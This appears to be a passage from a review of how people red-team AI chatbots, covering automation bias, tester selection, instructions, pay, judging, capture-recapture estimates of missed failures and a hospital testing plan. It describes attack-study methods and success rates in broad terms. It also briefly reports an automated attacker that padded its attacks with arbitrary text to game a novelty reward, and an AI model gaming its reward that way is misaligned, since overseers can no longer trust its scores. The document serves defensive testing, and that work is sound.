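In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human quiz teams took advice from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more often, over 10% of the time. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68% for correct advice. Teams can reasonably treat agreement as a good sign, but two models that learned from similar data may share a mistake. When one system supported a team's wrong answer, the team resisted good advice more and failed to adopt the correct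 answer 64.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining the verdicts of judges who had read a debate between two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Weighted voting, which counts some votes more than others, worked best for human judges and raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Single judges who read a debate improved by 16.3 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, so most of the improvement with voting may have come from reading both sides.

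The study also found that when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority judge who was right switched to the wrong answer more often than one who was wrong switched to the right answer, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Language models made more than 75,000 of the study's judgments and people made only 507, so the finding may describe groups of models better than groups of people.

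Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, without discussing it. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen any AI advice, decides. From more than 41,000 existing human judgments, the researchers calculated that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

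The method did worse when the AI was wrong. Its accuracy in those cases was 11.9 points lower than that of people with AI advice, and 17.2 points lower than that of people working alone. A wrong AI answer is accepted if either of the two people agrees with it, and the second person rejected it only 47% of the time. The method was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, where the gain over giving advice was 10.4 points. If those gains and losses held for the shop's flags, 70% of which are correct, the method would still improve overall accuracy by nearly four points. But it would be a poor choice if the reviewers' main job were to catch the model's mistakes.

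None of these experiments compared people who voted separately with people who discussed the same wrong flags before voting. The flight simulation is the closest test of whether a group corrects a shared machine error, and the crews did no better than individuals. The evidence for separate votes is somewhat stronger, but it comes mostly from calculations based on individual judgments.

### From medicine and data checking to red teaming

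People accept wrong output in enough different tasks that it very likely happens in red teaming too. The rates are much less likely to carry over, partly because so many of the suggestions in the experiments were wrong. The share was four in seven in Beck and colleagues' scored tables, 30% in the later mammograms and 25% in Recchia and colleagues' questions.

Failures are usually much rarer in red teaming, so even a fairly accurate model's flags can be mostly wrong. If 20 of the shopping assistant's 1,000 replies are failures, a model that catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the harmless replies will produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. Only two of the 933 unflagged replies will be failures. Someone reviewing the flags will get regular practice at rejecting wrong ones. Someone checking the unflagged replies would have to read more than 450, on average, to find each failure, and could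 easily stop paying attention.

Vague criteria make over-acceptance harder to measure. An emissions figure is either right or wrong, but reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is insulting. Planted flags therefore have to be clearly wrong, such as a flag for an unauthorized discount on a reply that offered no discount. Reviewers will probably catch more of these than of subtle mistakes, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with swapped digits, so the measured over-acceptance rate may be too low.

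Red-teamers also start out more suspicious than most of the people in these experiments, but mainly of the target. A false flag reports the kind of failure they expect and are often paid to find, so their suspicion could make them accept more false flags, even if it also made them question a verdict that a reply was safe. In the flight simulation, participants did better when the researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system they were using. A red-teamer who is told to distrust the shopping assistant gets no such warning about the program that flags its replies.

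## Design choices that improve human testing

Organizers make most of the decisions that shape a red-teaming exercise before the attacks begin. Researchers have tested few of these decisions with human participants, so much of the usual advice comes from developers' experience or from experiments with programs.

### The question to answer

Ahmad and colleagues recommend that each area of testing start from a question about who might come to harm, and from what. A hospital might ask whether its chatbot would tell a patient to stay at home if she played down her chest pain. That question helps the hospital decide whom to recruit and what would count as a failure, whereas "Is this chatbot safe?" gives testers little to work with. Ahmad and colleagues find human testers most useful where no reliable benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) exists yet.

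Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers focus too much on models and too little on the systems around them. The hospital's model might write sound advice that the app cuts off halfway, or the app might send urgent messages to an inbox that nobody reads at night. Testing the model alone would miss both problems. Majumdar and colleagues would also start red teaming before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. This is sensible, but they present no experiment to support it. Testing a whole system also takes longer, so a small team may cover less of the model.

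Complaints from users can help an organizer choose questions. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted dialogues from three red-teaming exercises, and dialogues that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory, into twenty topics. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the user-flagged dialogues but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. Red-teamers may therefore be spending very little time on the requests that most often go wrong for users, although the dialogues came from different systems and users may flag a reply that is only annoying.

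### Who takes part

Organizations should choose testers according to the questions they want the testing to answer. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying testers' education, age, location and languages. Majumdar and colleagues want mixed teams, in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulations, and specialists judge the effects in their own field.

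People with different backgrounds probably find different failures, but neither paper tests this. The tests of expertise described earlier could check it, and an organizer can build one into an ordinary exercise. Weidinger and colleagues assigned half the attacks aimed at a demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders, which allows a direct comparison with little extra work.

Because a few people often make most of the attacks, organizers can limit how many each person contributes, or check whether their conclusions still hold when they exclude the most active people. Ganguli and colleagues ran a similar check and found that accounting for unusually prolific or effective crowdworkers made no significant difference to their main results.

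If the budget allows, the organizer should also split the testers into two teams that don't share findings. The testers collaborate less, but the organizer can roughly estimate how many failures both teams missed.

### Access to the target

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

| Version | What testing it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, no safeguards | What the underlying model can do | Hard to use and unlike the product |
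| Before launch, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Still unlike the product |
| Before launch, all safeguards | Whether the surrounding system catches what the model lets through | May lack the monitoring that starts at launch |
| After launch | How the complete product behaves | Customers are already using it |

How testers access the system also matters. An API lets them send many prompts automatically, while the finished app leads them to behave more like customers. A dedicated testing page can show several replies to the same prompt side by side, which makes it easier to see whether a failure is a fluke.

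The comparison is based on OpenAI's experience. OpenAI doesn't report giving similar groups different kinds of access and counting what each found, so the size of these effects is unknown. A hospital that buys its model from a developer may have no access to early versions. Its best option is probably to test a complete copy of its own system, filled with fictitious patient records.

### Instructions

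Feffer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on instructions. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then tested some of the differences they had found. The instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a risk, its length, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the participants' expertise, the target and how they access it, rules of conduct, the participants' role, the evaluation method, the required format, limits on time or queries, whether people work at the same time, and incentives.

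Instructions for people usually state an objective and often list things not to do, while instructions for programs usually assign a role and often say that ordinary rules don't apply.

The researchers took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried each one on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attempts. After technical failures, 20,812 replies were usable. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

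| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at an intermediate level / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Examples went with the largest difference, 7.3 percentage points. Very broad and very specific risks both did better than intermediate ones, but by only 2.2 points and 1.2 points. The advantage of very specific risks also came entirely from one area:

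| Area of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Very specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Making a risk more specific also changed its subject. Under loss of autonomy, the intermediate version was about copyright, and the most specific was a request for a long passage from a particular novel. Each area had only one such request, so different requests might have given different results. Naming a narrow risk can probably help or hurt, depending on how well the target guards against it.

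The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers didn't add or remove these features experimentally. Two of the original five texts had examples and two had definitions. The UK institute's text had both and was by far the longest, at 373 words. Some other quality of these texts could therefore explain the differences. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, neither examples (*p* = 0.083) nor definitions (*p* = 0.182) had a clear effect in the main test, which allowed for other differences between the five texts. Both effects became highly significant when the researchers stopped allowing for those differences.

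The length result is also uncertain. Long texts had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better after the researchers adjusted for the other features. Length made no clear difference on a proprietary frontier model tested separately.

Together, the four features explained about 6% of the variation in success. Across five fairly similar targets, a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31 and a typical change of risk area by 1.24, so Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of risk matters nearly as much as the choice of target. Adding the frontier model as a sixth target would raise the factor for the target to about 5.7, based on the researchers' figures.

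All the attackers were programs, so the effects on people remain untested, and there are good reasons to expect them to differ. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may have triggered the models' safety training and led to refusals. A human red-teamer has no such training and might use a definition to avoid wasting time on replies that don't count. She might also skim a 373-word text that a program would process in full. Examples could give her a useful start, or they could keep her close to the first idea she saw, as some students found with AI suggestions.

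This experiment therefore doesn't justify removing definitions of harm. The definitions may make the remaining reports easier to judge, even if they lower the number of successes. An organizer could make better use of the results by randomly assigning people to two versions of the instructions that differ in only one feature.

Weidinger and colleagues studied instructions given to people but made no such comparison. Their 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Software generated each person's instructions by combining a rule to break, a degree of hostility and a type of use, such as searching for information. For some rules, it also named a demographic group. The red-teamer chose the topic.

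The researchers say this gave better coverage than two earlier exercises, based on a map that places similar conversations close together. Their topic counts support that claim less clearly. The three most common topics accounted for 56% of the conversations in their exercise, compared with 52% in Ganguli and colleagues' and 43% in a set from DEF CON. The top three in their exercise were gender bias, racism and medicine, which their instructions had asked for. The study is good evidence that instructions can steer people toward chosen risks, but weaker evidence that they make people explore more widely.

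Giving participants freedom doesn't guarantee variety either. McGregor and colleagues report that the 2024 DEF CON organizers deliberately gave little direction, hoping for creative ideas, but most participants targeted the safety filter. One compromise is to start with an open session and then assign topics that nobody has tried. This seems likely to help, but I know of no test of it.

### Time and pay

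In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. None of the exercises discussed here randomly assigned red-teamers to different pay schemes, so estimates of each scheme's likely effects rest on reasoning and on what happened in particular contests.

Paying testers for each success encourages them to find an attack that works and repeat it, as the $50 prizes at DEF CON did. They have little reason to attempt a difficult target, investigate a rare but serious failure or measure how often a failure occurs. A tester who spends a day failing to break a target earns nothing, even though the organizer has learned something useful about it.

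Prizes for the shortest attack encourage simple inputs that many people could type, and short attacks are quicker to judge. But these prizes also lead testers to neglect failures that develop slowly. A medical chatbot might answer a first question well but, ten messages later, no longer take into account that the patient is on a blood thinner. One contest in Feffer and colleagues' review gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns, so its entrants had no reason to look for such failures.

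Rewarding people for finding new kinds of failure should discourage repetition, but they may then neglect serious failures that somebody has already reported, or present an old failure as a new one. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem with an automated attacker, which was rewarded for variety and could raise its score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. The researchers added a penalty for length and multiplied the separate rewards together, so that a very low score on one would pull down the total. An organizer could apply the same idea to people by paying a novelty bonus only for confirmed failures with a new cause, not for reworded attacks.

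Hourly pay avoids most of these distortions. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time spent so that nobody had a reason to rush. But hourly pay also gives people less reason to persist when the work gets hard, and bounties might help with that. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid red-teamers attacked an ordinary version of GPT-5 Mini and a more robust one, usually with a $510 bounty for each combination of model and type of task. They averaged 33 attempts per task on the ordinary version, with a 36% success rate, and 52 on the robust one, with a 12% success rate. The bounty may have kept them going, but the difference in attempts could also arise because people who succeed early have less reason to continue.

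*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, advises researchers to decide which behavior they want before designing a bonus, and to try the bonus on a small group first. Red teams could reasonably start with hourly pay and a modest bonus for confirmed new failures, though this combination is untested.

### AI help

An organizer can have people attack without help first and turn on AI suggestions once they run out of ideas, to get the benefit of the suggestions with less of the anchoring that students in Park and colleagues' study described. The organizer can also hide the machine's verdict until a reviewer has recorded her own, given the evidence that people accept such verdicts too readily. Neither arrangement has been tested directly in red teaming.

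Software is a safer choice for work that requires little judgment, such as rewording a successful attack, repeating it, and rerunning it after a fix.

### Judging

Weidinger and colleagues describe a procedure that other organizers could copy. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, and members of the targeted group judged those about stereotypes. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three.

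Written reasons can show whether judges disagree about the facts or about what is acceptable. But the procedure misses some important disagreements. Ratings of 2 and 3 fall on opposite sides of the middle of the scale, but they wouldn't go to a third judge because they are only one point apart. A hospital should probably have another clinician review every disagreement about whether a reply is dangerous. The third judge also isn't independent, because she has read the others' arguments. If she gave a first rating before reading them, it would help show how much they influenced her.

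Ahmad and colleagues write that when no existing policy covers a finding, the developer has to create one or change how it wants the model to behave. Judges shouldn't have to make that decision alone during an exercise. They also need enough time, as the queue at DEF CON showed, so the organizer should book them before deciding how many testers to recruit.

### Reporting

A success rate leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six measures for automated attackers, most of which would also suit people:

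- Different confirmed failures found per hour
- The share of risk categories in which testers found a failure
- How severe the failures are
- The share of reported failures that turn out to be false, estimated by having experts check a sample from each category
- How often a failure happens again when someone repeats the attack
- How much the attacks differ from known ones

These measures can conflict. A team that spends time repeating attacks will find fewer new failures per hour, but the developer will learn which failures happen reliably.

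Feffer and colleagues argue that the report should also include the instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions if publishing them would help attackers. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether testers found no privacy failures or never looked for any. The developer may also need to restrict who can read the successful attacks, since these could help attackers too.

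Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem until someone has fixed it and checked that the fix hasn't caused another. They say red teaming without this tracking is only a performance. That is a little harsh, since a finding can also stop a launch, but an organizer should at least name the person responsible for each fix.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose two separate teams test the same chatbot. The first confirms 30 failures, the second confirms 25, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 45 different failures.

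The second team found 10 of the first team's 30, or one-third. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 25 findings should be one-third of all the failures, which gives a total of 75:

Estimated total = (30 × 25) / 10 = 75

By this estimate, the teams have found 60% of all failures, with 30 still undiscovered. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use versions of it to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. *STADS* (2018) applies similar reasoning to software testing, treating what the tests discover as species.

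The calculation assumes that:

- Both teams test the same version, and nobody fixes anything in between
- Every finding is real, and the judge recognizes when two reports describe the same failure
- One team's findings don't influence the other's
- Every failure is equally easy to find

The last assumption is almost certainly false. *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013), which estimates the number of bird species in North America, points out that the missing species tend to be those that are hard to observe. The same is probably true of chatbot failures. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team will find 30 failures and the two teams will have 13 in common, which gives an estimate of only about 69.

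The estimate is also too low when the teams look in the same places. If they had shared 20 findings instead of 10, the estimate would have been about 38. They would have found 35 of those, so the work would have looked nearly finished. But the overlap might only have come from reading the same examples or taking the same training course. The estimate is therefore usually best treated as a minimum.

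The estimate can also be too high if the organizer gives the teams different topics or the judge overlooks duplicates, because either mistake shrinks the overlap. With only five shared findings, the estimate would double to 150. Small counts add further uncertainty. Even if every assumption holds, a rough 95% confidence interval for the original example runs from about 55 to 110.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a related formula, notes that such estimates cover only what the same sampling process could still find. If both teams type in English, their results provide no evidence about failures in Spanish or in spoken conversation.

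### A plan for a medical chatbot

Suppose a hospital has a chatbot for patients who have just gone home after surgery. It answers questions about medicines and symptoms, reads discharge notes and books appointments. The hospital recruits 12 testers and divides them into two similar teams, each with two clinicians, a pharmacist, two former patients and a security specialist. The plan below combines the better-supported choices with some that are only plausible, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

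| Task | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Both | Staff and patients write a list, then a model suggests additions and people decide which to keep |
| Make the first attacks | People | The two teams work separately, without AI help |
| Cover neglected topics | Both | Testers receive assigned topics and can ask for AI suggestions |
| Search for privacy leaks and prompt injections | Both | Security specialists set the goals, and an automated attacker searches for ways to achieve them |
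| Reword and repeat successful attacks | Program | It runs each one 20 times on the same version |
| Check citations | Both | A program finds the cited papers, and a clinician checks whether they support the advice |
| Give the first verdict | People | Clinicians judge replies without seeing any machine verdict |
| Give the second verdict | Program | It judges the same replies separately |
| Settle disagreements | People | Another clinician judges without seeing either verdict |
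| Decide what to fix and whether to launch | People | Named managers record their decisions and reasons |
| Retest after each update | Program | It repeats the old attacks, and clinicians check a sample of the results |

Everyone works on a complete copy of the system with fictitious patients. The risks include missed emergencies, wrong doses, and disclosure of another patient's notes, as well as the overconfident answers and invented citations that Ahmad and colleagues list among their questions for medical testing. Former patients may be especially useful because they can describe symptoms vaguely or leave out a medicine they don't think matters, as real patients do.

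Both teams start with the same one-page brief, which defines harm but gives no examples. In the second session, a randomly chosen half of each team receives examples. Twelve testers are too few to show whether the examples help, but several hospitals could combine their results. Testers earn an hourly wage and can skip distressing topics without losing pay. The hospital awards bonuses for new kinds of failure only after both teams have finished, so that neither team learns what the other has found.

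The hospital has to plan for the time clinicians will spend judging reports. If each tester submits 15 reports and two clinicians spend ten minutes on each, the first round will take 60 hours of clinicians' time. If that is too much, the hospital should recruit fewer testers or limit the number of reports.

For each reply, the clinician first records whether it is a failure, how severe it is and why. The software locks this answer before it shows her the program's verdict. She can then change her answer if she gives a reason, and the record keeps both versions. The hospital also plants some wrong verdicts to measure how often she accepts them, and gives her a sample of replies that neither the testers nor the program flagged.

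People who have already recorded an answer often ignore good advice, so a clinician who has not yet given one settles any remaining disagreement. Berger and colleagues' similar arrangement did worse when the machine was wrong, so the hospital treats possible emergencies more cautiously. If even one clinician considers the reply dangerous, the hospital keeps the finding open and a senior doctor reviews it before launch.
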